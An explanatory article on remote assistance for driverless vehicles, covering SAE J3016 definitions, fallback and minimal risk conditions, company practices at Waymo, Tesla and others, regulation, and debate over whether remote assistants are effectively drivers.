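# Remote assistance for automated driving systems: its purpose, how it works and its limits

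## Automated driving systems and the situations they are not designed for

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, without a human driver, under the conditions for which the manufacturer designed them. The best-known use is the driverless taxi, or robotaxi. A passenger orders a car by phone, the car arrives with nobody at the wheel, and the ADS steers, brakes and monitors the road until the passenger gets out. Because these cars meet situations that their designers did not plan for, the companies that run them also keep people on duty in distant operations centres. A vehicle that cannot carry on can send one of these people a request for information or advice, which engineers call remote assistance, and the ADS then uses the reply to continue driving.

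Driverless services are no longer small. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas that month (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In September 2026 it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. On nearly half of the miles the car carried no passenger, so nobody aboard could get out and move an obstacle such as a traffic cone.

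How often a fleet meets rare situations depends more on the distance it drives than on the number of rides it gives. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in February 2026, when the company's fleet was still 3,000 vehicles, it drove over four million miles a week, or some 1,300 miles per vehicle. If, for illustration, once every 10,000 miles (about what many people drive in a year) a vehicle met a scene it could not resolve, four million miles would still bring 400 such scenes a week, or nearly sixty a day.

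### The driving task, its conditions and the levels

Engineers take most of their vocabulary for automated driving from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. This edition, published in April 2021, replaced one from June 2018. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent but has a different number.

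An ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying whatever is on or near the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. SAE International calls some of this work operational, meaning the small, split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane, and some of it tactical, such as choosing a speed or deciding whether to overtake. Decisions about whether, when and where to travel are strategic and fall outside the task, so a passenger who sends a robotaxi to the airport is not driving it.

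Manufacturers currently design each ADS to work only under certain conditions, which can include kinds of road, speeds, weather, places and times of day. These conditions are its operational design domain, or ODD. One of the examples in J3016 is a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so after dark that vehicle is outside its ODD, even on the right base and at the right speed.

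J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. Below Level 3, a human is still driving, however much the software helps. At Level 3, the ADS performs the entire driving task within its ODD, but a person must stay ready to take over. A typical Level 3 feature drives in motorway traffic jams. The person need not supervise it, but when the jam clears, the ADS alerts them to take the wheel and keeps driving for at least several seconds.

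At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, because the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a suitable stop by itself whenever it cannot go on driving. Everyone aboard is a passenger, including someone asleep in the driver's seat. A robotaxi confined to one city is a Level 4 vehicle. Level 5 would mean the same ability with no ODD, anywhere a typically skilled human could drive. The levels are based on what the manufacturer intends, not on quality. SAE International attaches no requirements to them, and holds that no complete set of tests could establish a vehicle's level from outside.

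The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) describes the surroundings in which the system is designed to operate. A situation within the ODD can still exceed the system's design capabilities, meaning what it can handle by itself. For example, a dry, well-marked city street at noon may be within the ODD, but there could be a mattress on the road, a parade, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way.

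### Four kinds of limit

A part of the vehicle can fail even on an ordinary street. In one example in J3016, a computing module in a Level 4 ADS stops working, and the ADS switches to a spare module to bring the vehicle to a stop.

An ADS can also reach the limits of its ODD while the vehicle is working properly. For example, when a Level 4 feature designed for freeways reaches the end of the freeway, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who will have to drive the rest of the way. If that person sleeps through the alert, the ADS stops the vehicle itself. Some ODD limits are less clear, because rain can get heavier gradually and lane markings can fade in patches. J3016 allows an ADS to continue through a brief lapse in such conditions without treating it as an exit from the ODD.

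A harder case arises when every component works and the conditions are ones the system was designed for, but the software cannot interpret the scene. J3016 gives the example of an ADS that stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A person looking through the vehicle's cameras sees that the object is an empty bag.

The software may also interpret the scene correctly and still have no permissible move. Take unannounced roadworks, another of the J3016 examples, and add a solid centre line. The ADS classifies the cones, the closed lane and the free lane beyond the line without any mistake. But its rules forbid crossing a solid line into a lane for oncoming traffic, and no other way round exists. Such rules are there for good reason, since a car that crossed solid lines whenever its planner found an advantage in it would be a menace. A human driver would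 wait for a gap and go round. (If the software had failed to make sense of the cones, the same roadworks would be a problem of interpretation instead, and from the pavement the two would look identical: a car standing still.)

In J3016, only a system failure or an exit from the ODD triggers the procedure known as fallback, so the bag and the roadworks do not. SAE International covers them under remote assistance, as situations that the ADS "cannot manage", and states that the roadworks are inside the vehicle's ODD.

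Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) question, in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, whether an ADS that cannot get through the roadworks alone is still within its ODD. They work from the same definitions, under which an ODD is where a system is "specifically designed to function". One answer is that a manufacturer may design a system to work on city streets without promising that it will get past every obstacle there, and the roadworks example only makes sense on that reading. Their question still matters for safety, because if the link to the remote assistant drops halfway through the roadworks, the ADS has to make a sensible stop in the place where it needed help.

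German law comes closer to making this distinction. As Brettin and colleagues quote it, the Road Traffic Act lists reaching a "system limit" separately from a technical malfunction and from the limits of the defined operating range. In all three cases, though, the vehicle must put itself into a state that minimises risk. Brettin and colleagues think this probably means stopping rather than continuing the trip with remote help, which leaves the legal status of a request for advice unclear.

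### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is what happens when the ADS can no longer perform the driving task normally. At Level 4 it runs roughly as follows.

1. The ADS, which monitors its own performance and the state of the vehicle, detects a relevant failure or an approaching edge of the ODD.
2. It leaves normal driving and begins the fallback, perhaps at reduced speed or with a restricted range of steering. For a short time it may drive outside its ODD.
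3. It heads for a stopping place that suits the fault and the surroundings. This can be a spot in its present path or the road shoulder, and with a mild enough fault it can be the depot.
4. It stops, and may then switch on the hazard lamps, disable the motor and call for roadside help.

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a person may have to bring the vehicle to this state instead of the ADS, but can also drive on if the vehicle still runs. If a severe failure disables the ADS itself, such as the loss of backup power after the main supply has gone, a simpler vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal risk condition.

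Drafters at the United Nations have moved from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, records one of the changes, a draft amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". ISO (2024), in its standard on the stopping manoeuvre, keeps "minimal risk condition" and separates a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder. The newer term is weaker and probably more accurate, because the stop has reduced the risk but nobody has shown that the risk is as small as possible.

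The UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July 2026 gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). It would require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). In April 2026, SAE's amendment proposal, *ADS* (2026), identified a gap in the draft, which required a report when a vehicle failed to reach the mitigated risk condition but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place.

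A vehicle can reach such a condition and still be in an unsafe place, because the definition concerns the risk of a crash and a stationary car can do harm without crashing. Koopman and Widen (2024) point to many reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with the work of emergency responders. Often the vehicle had stopped to lower the risk of a crash and was blocking the responders' way. Crash statistics would not include a two-minute delay to an ambulance crew stuck behind it.

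A stop can also cause a crash. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's group simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, stopping this way is unsafe. The result applies to braking without regard to the surroundings. An ADS that still perceives the road can brake more gently or stop in a better place, and Brettin and colleagues would reserve the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for stops that take the surroundings into account.

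In the cases of the bag and the roadworks, the vehicle may just stand in its lane and wait for an answer. Specialists disagree about how to classify a vehicle in that position, but the classification makes no difference to the driver stuck behind it. Every minute the vehicle waits causes disruption, mostly for people who never chose to ride in it.

### "Beyond its design capabilities"

A vehicle can receive remote help without operating beyond its design capabilities. In the example of the bag, the ADS detects a large object, stops and requests help, all as its designers intended. The remote assistant recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS then drives over the bag, and it still steers, monitors the road and brakes if a cyclist swerves in front. J3016 states that the ADS performs the complete driving task even while a person assists it. In Waymo's system, the ADS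 can also reject the advice.

So the ADS did nothing outside its design. A person supplied the one judgement it lacked, which was what the object was. The vehicle and the person together went further than the ADS could have gone alone, so any claim about extended capability applies to both together.

An automated driving system can leave its operational design domain without detecting that it has done so. Brettin and colleagues include this among the ways a vehicle can meet the edge of its domain. The system then keeps driving in conditions it was not designed for, and if something fails there, even a safe stop is not guaranteed. Because its software has not detected a problem, nothing prompts it to request remote assistance.

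## What remote assistance is meant to add

SAE International defined remote assistance in the 2021 edition of J3016, largely for companies that run driverless vehicles within set parts of a city. In an interview, *SAE revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021), the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, called remote assistance "one of the thorniest issues" in the revision.

How companies use remote assistance is harder to find out. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies a list of questions. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters. The companies were describing themselves to a sceptical legislator, so the letters are probably better evidence of what each company intends than of how well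 its remote assistance works.

### The J3016 definition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines remote assistance narrowly, as "event-driven" information or advice that a remotely located human provides to a vehicle in driverless operation. Its purpose is "to facilitate trip continuation when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage".

"Event-driven" means that a person becomes involved only after something happens. Remote assistants at Waymo wait in a common pool. One takes a request, usually handles it within seconds, and returns to the pool. The assistant's next request may come from a car in another city. Nobody follows a particular car through its trip, which is why Waymo rejects the comparison with airline dispatchers. ISO's draft standard on remote support, *Road Vehicles*, also treats the "remote monitor" and the "remote assistant" as separate roles.

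The word "remotely" excludes people at the scene. A police officer who waves a robotaxi past a crash also gives it information, but the ADS has to detect the officer's signal through its own sensors.

"Information or advice" covers both facts (that object is an empty bag) and suggestions (go round on the left). SAE International also allows the person to give the ADS a revised goal or task. Choosing a destination or departure time is dispatching, even when the same person also provides remote assistance. In practice, remote assistants may also do work that has little to do with advice. According to Tesla's letter, its remote assistants can change a car's destination, unlock its doors and restart its systems.

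"Driverless operation" means that the vehicle is empty or carries only passengers. If an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over, a call to the operations centre is not remote assistance in the J3016 sense, even if the exchange is similar. J3016 defines a trip as running from a point of origin to a destination, so the only purpose in its definition of remote assistance is to get the vehicle to its destination, not to prevent crashes or reassure passengers.

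### Narrower and wider versions

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry group within SAE. Aurora, a member, says it led the group's work on defining remote assistance. The resulting best practice, AVSC (2023), keeps the J3016 definition and adds a process in which the vehicle collects data, a trigger leads to a request, and a remote assistant responds. Triggers are circumstances that "exceed ADS design capabilities". The AVSC expects the ADS to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition in these circumstances, whereas J3016 requires this only after a failure or an exit from the ODD.

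The AVSC describes the benefit as better "system performance and utilization". A vehicle that spends less time stuck is more useful to its owner. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote assistance improves availability, not safety, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. If so, frequent requests might make a fleet expensive to run without making it dangerous.

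The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) defines remote assistance more broadly. The information can go to the vehicle, its occupants or other road users, and it can serve safety and comfort as well as the trip. A note excludes driving, fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions". Because of the word "immediate", a remote assistant could still tell a stopped car to move out of a fire engine's way, which serves safety but can take a few seconds. Pressing a stop button because a child has run into the road would be excluded. BSI also dropped the term "event-driven", which was in its 2022 version, so under the current wording a person who watched one car all day and offered it advice would still be giving remote assistance.

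*Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s 2026 rules, follows J3016 closely but adds that a remote assistant may also alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. This covers cases where a person notices a problem before the ADS detects it, perhaps while looking through the cameras for another reason.

### Continuing the trip

All these definitions share the goal of getting a stuck vehicle moving again. Otherwise, the company has to send someone to it, and the passenger has to wait or find another ride.

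Many of the difficulties that prompt a request disappear without a remote assistant's help, for example when a delivery van drives off or the ADS finds a gap. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said that its ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before a remote assistant answers. Measuring success by the share of requests after which the vehicle completes its trip without anyone going out to fetch it would therefore overstate the benefit of remote assistance.

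Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests. In 80 cases the ADS resolves the problem before the answer arrives, in 15 the answer gets the vehicle moving, and in 5 someone has to drive out to the vehicle. Then 95 trips continue, but only 15 of them because of remote assistance. Its success rate among the 20 vehicles that needed help is 75%, which is a more useful figure than 95%.

The companies mostly measure how well their staff perform. Motional tracks how many interactions its remote assistants complete successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve a request, while Waymo grades its staff on correctness and handling time. Waymo (2025) reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025, including a visit of several days, and confirmed that it follows the AVSC best practice. The audit is evidence of sound procedure, but a company could follow the procedure and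 still leave many cars stranded.

### Clearing the lane

A separate goal is to get the vehicle out of other people's way, which it can do even if it abandons its trip. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a truck needed to pass a Waymo car on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive onto private driveways, but guidance from a remote assistant let this one make more room, and the truck got through.

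The natural unit here is minutes of obstruction, counted from when the vehicle stops rather than when somebody opens the request for assistance. California has begun to collect something close to this. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization", meaning a stop in an active travel lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. Each report gives the number of minutes, what the company tried first, and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The reports don't cover a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away on a remote assistant's advice.

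An incident in Austin, Texas, in March 2026 would have met the Californian definition. During the response to a mass shooting, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road partway through a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, got in about half a minute later, and took nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car to a parking garage. According to Waymo, the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

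Remote staff helped the officer take over the car, but the officer cleared the lane. Three minutes is a short time to clear a breakdown but a long time to delay an ambulance, which is a reason to report obstructions of emergency vehicles separately instead of averaging them with other stoppages.

### Confirming a judgement

An ADS may also request help with a decision that it could have made itself. AutoVision News describes an example from the AVSC best practice in which road workers have sprayed temporary lane lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS detects the lines and where they lead, and requests confirmation before following them. The remote assistant looks at the images and approves.

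A company could test whether such confirmations are useful by recording what the ADS was about to do, comparing it with the remote assistant's answer, and checking afterwards which was right. If remote assistants agreed 999 times in 1,000 and the ADS was right each time, the confirmations would delay the vehicle for very little benefit. If they often disagreed and the human was usually right, the confirmations would be catching real mistakes.

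Practice has moved away from J3016's definition of remote assistance, which covers situations that the ADS cannot manage. Waymo told Senator Markey that its ADS sends requests in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", and called this a safety redundancy.

Under J3016's wording, a vehicle makes a request only when it could not continue without a person, so the number of requests is a fair measure of how often the fleet depends on people. On Waymo's account, that number is too high because it includes cars that would have continued anyway. If most requests do resolve themselves, as Waymo says, that is a good reason not to treat every request as a case where the vehicle needed a person to continue.

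But if a confirmation is a safety redundancy, the person contributes to safety, and Koopman's division between availability and safety no longer holds for those requests. An ADS can also be wrong when its confidence is high, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

One practical test of whether a vehicle needs remote assistance is what it does when nobody answers its request. If it proceeds after a moment, it did not need the person, but if it stays where it is, it depends on the person for as long as it stays, even if its software could have handled the situation.

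Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, some still sent remote assistance requests to confirm that choice. The Spokesman-Review reported that the company described a "concentrated spike" in requests, and that a spokesman said some vehicles "remained stationary longer than usual".

### Helping riders and emergency services

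Only the British definition includes advice to people, but in practice the teams that assist vehicles often advise people too. Tesla's riders can call a remote assistant over two-way audio. Waymo has a group of senior remote assistants, all in the United States, who deal with collisions, speak to police and riders, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates this work. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving empty up the next street at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked, struck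 her, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived.

In this account, the remote assistant appears only after the collision. The ADS was responsible for braking for the girl, and Waymo states that it does not design its requests for remote assistance to help avoid collisions in real time. The assistant's 911 call falls outside J3016's definition of remote assistance because it gave the vehicle no information or advice. The directions were advice to the vehicle, but their purpose was to clear the lane.

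Moving a car after a crash can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. It stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. A remote assistant who checks the cameras before the car moves has a chance to see that someone is lying there.

Remote assistance would meet this goal if someone called an ambulance soon after a crash and gave the right location, a frightened rider quickly reached a person, and a police officer could quickly get control of the car. The NTSB's preliminary account of the Santa Monica collision gives no times for the call or the move, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

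### Supplying training data

Each answer also leaves a record of a difficult scene and a human's solution to it. According to Motional's letter, human-reviewed vehicle paths, combined with the vehicle's data from that moment, can become training data that reduce the need for help later. Aurora also records its sessions and uses them to improve its product. If this works, vehicles will gradually need less remote assistance, which can be measured by tracking whether requests per mile fall for one kind of situation on comparable roads.

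Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

But a share doesn't show the total number of interactions. Suppose that in 2022 there were 1,000 interactions, 900 of them about static obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, a later share of 6% would mean about 6 obstacle interactions and a total of 106. If the others instead grew to 14,100, the share would also be 6% with all 900 obstacle interactions remaining, and Motional would be answering 15,000 requests, fifteen times as many as before.

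The two percentages show that the ratio of obstacle interactions to all others fell from 9 to 1 to about 0.064 to 1, a factor of roughly 140. Better software probably accounts for a good part of such a large change. Measuring its share would require the number of interactions of each kind and the miles driven, since a fleet that drives twice as far will meet about twice as many obstacles. It is also unclear whether these interactions count as remote assistance under J3016, which excludes help to a vehicle with a driver on standby. Senator Markey's staff describe Motional as typically operating with a person supervising in the vehicle.

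### The missing request rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to say how often their remote assistants help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Their reasons differ. Interiano wrote that the frequency varies and that operational details are proprietary. May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way of counting, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter and referred in general terms to trade secrets. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its ADS performs, and that the data would give competitors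 deep insight into its engineering progress.

May Mobility's concern about counting is reasonable. Some of Waymo's requests are only checks on whether a car is clean or occupied, and a company that counted those would look far more dependent on people than one that counted only suggested paths. But this supports agreeing on categories more than it supports publishing nothing. Waymo's two reasons are hard to reconcile, because a number that would show rivals how its engineering is progressing must carry some information about how well the ADS performs.

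The senator's office sees the refusals as hiding the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". The request rate alone would not show that level, because many requests may resolve without human help. Assessing it would also require the second number the senator asked for, the proportion of sessions in which a human's input changed the plan.

Without both numbers, people outside the companies cannot tell whether a robotaxi typically needs a person's answer once a trip or once in a thousand trips, or check whether the need is shrinking. Waymo says that improvements have "materially reduced" its requests per mile, but gives no figure.

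California's new rules will fill only part of the gap. A company that wants to test or deploy driverless vehicles there must tell the California DMV what triggers a request for remote assistance and how quickly people respond, but the rules' list of required details about remote operations does not include the number of requests. The immobilization reports cover only vehicles that a human had to drive or retrieve, so the department will learn how often remote assistance failed to get a car out of a traffic lane but not how often it succeeded.

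## How remote assistance differs from remote driving, and who is responsible

Six of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey told him their remote staff do not drive. Tesla said its staff can take control of a car, but only as a last resort. A driver needs a licence, has to obey traffic law and may have to answer in court for a crash. It is much less clear which of these duties fall on someone who only gives a vehicle advice.

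### Driving, monitoring and assisting

In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. In the simplest form, the person sits at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and screens, and the vehicle copies each movement a moment later. The definition in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, the state's rules for test vehicles, mentions real-time braking, steering, accelerating and gear-changing, and also covers a person who performs the fallback. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies objected that its first draft did not match industry standards, and the department changed its definitions of both "remote driver" and "remote assistant" to follow J3016.

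Remote monitoring means watching vehicles from a distance. It ranges from checking a map of the fleet for stopped cars to watching the road through one car's cameras, with a duty to step in if the car is about to make a mistake. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman calls the latter supervision and separates it from a role he names "Decide & Approve", in which a person only answers requests. A supervisor has to notice the problem, whereas someone who only answers requests cannot help unless the ADS detects it.

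Because the driving task includes watching the road, a supervisor performs part of it even if their only control is a stop button. Most of the companies describe a more limited role. Tesla wrote to Senator Markey that its remote assistants watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them one. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

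### Tests of the boundary

One test is who performs the driving task in real time. That task includes recognising objects and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and braking, so, read literally, the test counts a person who tells a car that a traffic light is green as performing part of it. J3016 avoids this result by assigning the whole task to the ADS even then. The words "real time" also help a little, because they exclude recognising an empty bag, which can wait half a minute. They don't exclude recognising a green light, which may have turned red by then.

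Remote driving and remote assistance also differ in whether the human can overrule the ADS. Under J3016, a remote driver can overrule it on steering and speed. In remote assistance, the ADS makes the final decision. At May Mobility, for example, it can reject, adjust or delay whatever the remote assistant suggests. California is a partial exception. Its rules require every remote assistant to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, so a remote assistant in California can overrule the ADS to stop the vehicle but not to make it move.

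A vehicle's ability to reject remote suggestions can also leave it stuck. When Waymo cars blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One, which Smith labelled as speculation, was that the remote assistants could reach the cars but had no suggestions that the cars would accept.

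The remaining test is whether safety depends on the remote person responding. Someone steering a car remotely at 30 mph cannot safely look away for five seconds. Aurora, by contrast, requires that a missing response, whatever the reason, not affect the safety of its trucks. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

This is a good test of what happens when nobody answers, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. A car waiting safely at a red light can become dangerous if a remote assistant wrongly tells it the light is green.

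### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to arrangements near the boundary.

| Arrangement | Real-time driving by the person? | Who has the last word? | Safe if nobody responds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer to a stopped car | No steering or braking, but perhaps recognition | The ADS, except on what it could not judge | Yes, if the car has stopped in a safe place |
| Path drawn by a person | Planning only, usually before the car moves | The ADS | Yes, if the car has stopped in a safe place |
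| Trajectory guidance | Yes, if the person keeps extending it as the car moves | Depends on the design | Only if the car can stop safely where the guidance ends |
| Waymo's 2 mph tool | Probably some | Unclear | The car is already stopped, possibly beside fast traffic |
| Tesla's direct control | Yes | The person, within limits, once the ADS grants access | Depends on how the car reacts when input ceases |

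How much a yes-or-no answer leaves to the ADS depends on the question. If the question is whether an object is an empty bag, the answer stays true and the ADS handles the rest. If the question is whether a light is red, the ADS has little with which to check the answer, since it sent the request because it could not tell. It can still watch for crossing traffic, which is a real safeguard, but it has almost no basis for using its right to refuse an answer about the light's colour.

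When a remote assistant draws a path, the ADS still steers, chooses the speed and watches the road. In an example from Motional, the assistant suggests two successive lane changes to get a car out of a congested pick-up area, and the ADS makes each change only if it detects no danger. Waymo pointed the senator to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The person's contribution is still considerable. May Mobility's remote assistants, for example, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", as well as telling it where to go. J3016 nevertheless classifies providing a new path around roadworks as assistance, which seems right as long as the person plans the path while the car is stationary and the ADS can reject it.

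A trajectory is a path with a speed or time attached to each point. Sending one short trajectory to a stationary car differs little from drawing a path for it. But if a person sends a new trajectory every few seconds while the car is moving, they are choosing its speed and path in live traffic, and the car will run out of trajectory if they stop sending them. This differs from remote driving only in that the person doesn't use a steering wheel.

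Waymo's tool is harder to classify as either remote assistance or remote driving. The company built it for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road without getting fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained member of its senior team in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

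Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and in the same letter it denied having anyone who could start driving a car remotely. Yet the person decides when the car moves and the tool sets the angle of its wheels, which is closer to steering than drawing a path is. Waymo says generally that its ADS refuses unsafe path suggestions. That may also apply to this tool, but Waymo's description of it in the letter does not say so. If the ADS keeps monitoring and can stop the car, the prompt is still advice, though very direct. If the ADS only carries out the command, this is remote driving, even though moving at walking pace makes it safer.

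Tesla's direct control is remote driving under any reading of J3016. The company authorises it only when every other intervention has failed, so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or its own field staff. A remote assistant can take control only at 2 mph or less, and once the ADS grants access, the car can go no faster than 10 mph. Tesla's other conditions include starting from a standstill, checking the quality of the connection and confirming that the vehicle is in good order. Without taking direct control, its staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards, a command that raises the same questions as Waymo's tool.

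Tesla's staff are remote assistants for most of a shift and remote drivers for perhaps a minute of it. A rule based on job title would not distinguish between the two activities, so it would make more sense to regulate each activity.

### Koopman's argument that robotaxis have remote drivers

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) says the line between driving and assisting is in the wrong place. He thinks the two are ends of a spectrum, and that for current systems, any remote assistance that involves vehicle motion should probably be called driving. In his main example, from January 2024, a remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider who had the right of way lost control and fell. No injuries were reported. Koopman suggests that the assistant was driving.

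Koopman makes the argument most fully in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, with a thought experiment that changes a streetcar one step at a time. The streetcar follows a fixed guideway, so the only driving left is stopping and starting at traffic lights.

1. A person aboard works the pedals, mistakes a red light for green, and causes a crash. Nearly everyone would hold this driver responsible.
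2. The same person moves to an operations centre, with a video feed and similar controls.
3. Two buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals.
4. The vehicle begins to handle most lights itself, while the person watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure of a colour, it now stops the vehicle and displays a question: is this light green or red?
6. The software becomes reliable enough that nobody watches. People wait in a call centre and connect only when the question appears. Their "go" is one input to a machine-learning system, which the company has trained so that pressing the button practically guarantees that the vehicle moves.
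7. The company changes the job title from remote operator to remote assistant, and announces that the software makes all the driving decisions.

The last step gives the person a new title but changes nothing technical. Koopman concludes that if the person was responsible for a wrong answer before the change, they still are.

Koopman applies the same reasoning to the companies' choice of words. A Waymo executive told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that a remote assistant's guidance was "just one additional input". Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and the person pressing it is certainly driving.

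The companies base their reply on the tasks the ADS continues to perform, which at Waymo include avoiding collisions. Aurora compares remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Zoox says its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The AVSC's best practice, which several of these companies cite or helped to write, goes further, stating that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task).

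Security is another argument against remote driving. Aurora designs its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely, which means an intruder who broke into its network could not do so either. A company that allows remote driving lacks this protection and has to rely on keeping intruders out.

The reply is strong for a drawn path, because the ADS can compare the suggestion with what its sensors detect. It is weak for a traffic light whose colour the ADS could not determine, and weakest in Koopman's streetcar example, where the vehicle cannot refuse. Koopman also says little about the change at step 6, where the person stops watching. A supervisor who misses a hazard has failed at the job, but someone in a call centre who was never connected to the vehicle has not. That person's only remaining duty is to answer carefully, which is narrower than a driver's duty but covers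 the moped rider's fall.

Koopman has also suggested that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help and then return to Level 4. This is harder to accept because a person has to supervise a Level 2 vehicle continuously, and on his own later account, someone who answers requests does not do that. In that later work, he rejects "driver or assistant?" as the wrong question and asks what each person contributes to safety. By the time he wrote *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he claimed that remote assistants do not drive cars down the street with steering wheels, but that calling them non-drivers "is not quite true either".

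The milder claim is much easier to defend. Air traffic controllers do not fly the aircraft, but they still have some responsibility for safety. Similarly, even if the companies are right that their staff are not driving, someone could still be at fault for a careless answer. The AVSC's statement is too strong either way, because a remote assistant's mistake has caused a car to enter a junction against a red light, and federal investigators have described another mistake that contributed to a Waymo car in Austin passing a stopped school bus.

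### Smith's argument about Level 3

Smith classifies the vehicle by how it behaves while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he accepts that it is Level 4. If it simply pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better class.

His reasoning follows from the definitions of the levels, since a Level 4 system may not rely on a person to handle its problems. A car that stops in a live lane and stays there until somebody answers is, in effect, relying on a person, and it blocks the traffic behind it whether that person is in Michigan or in the driver's seat.

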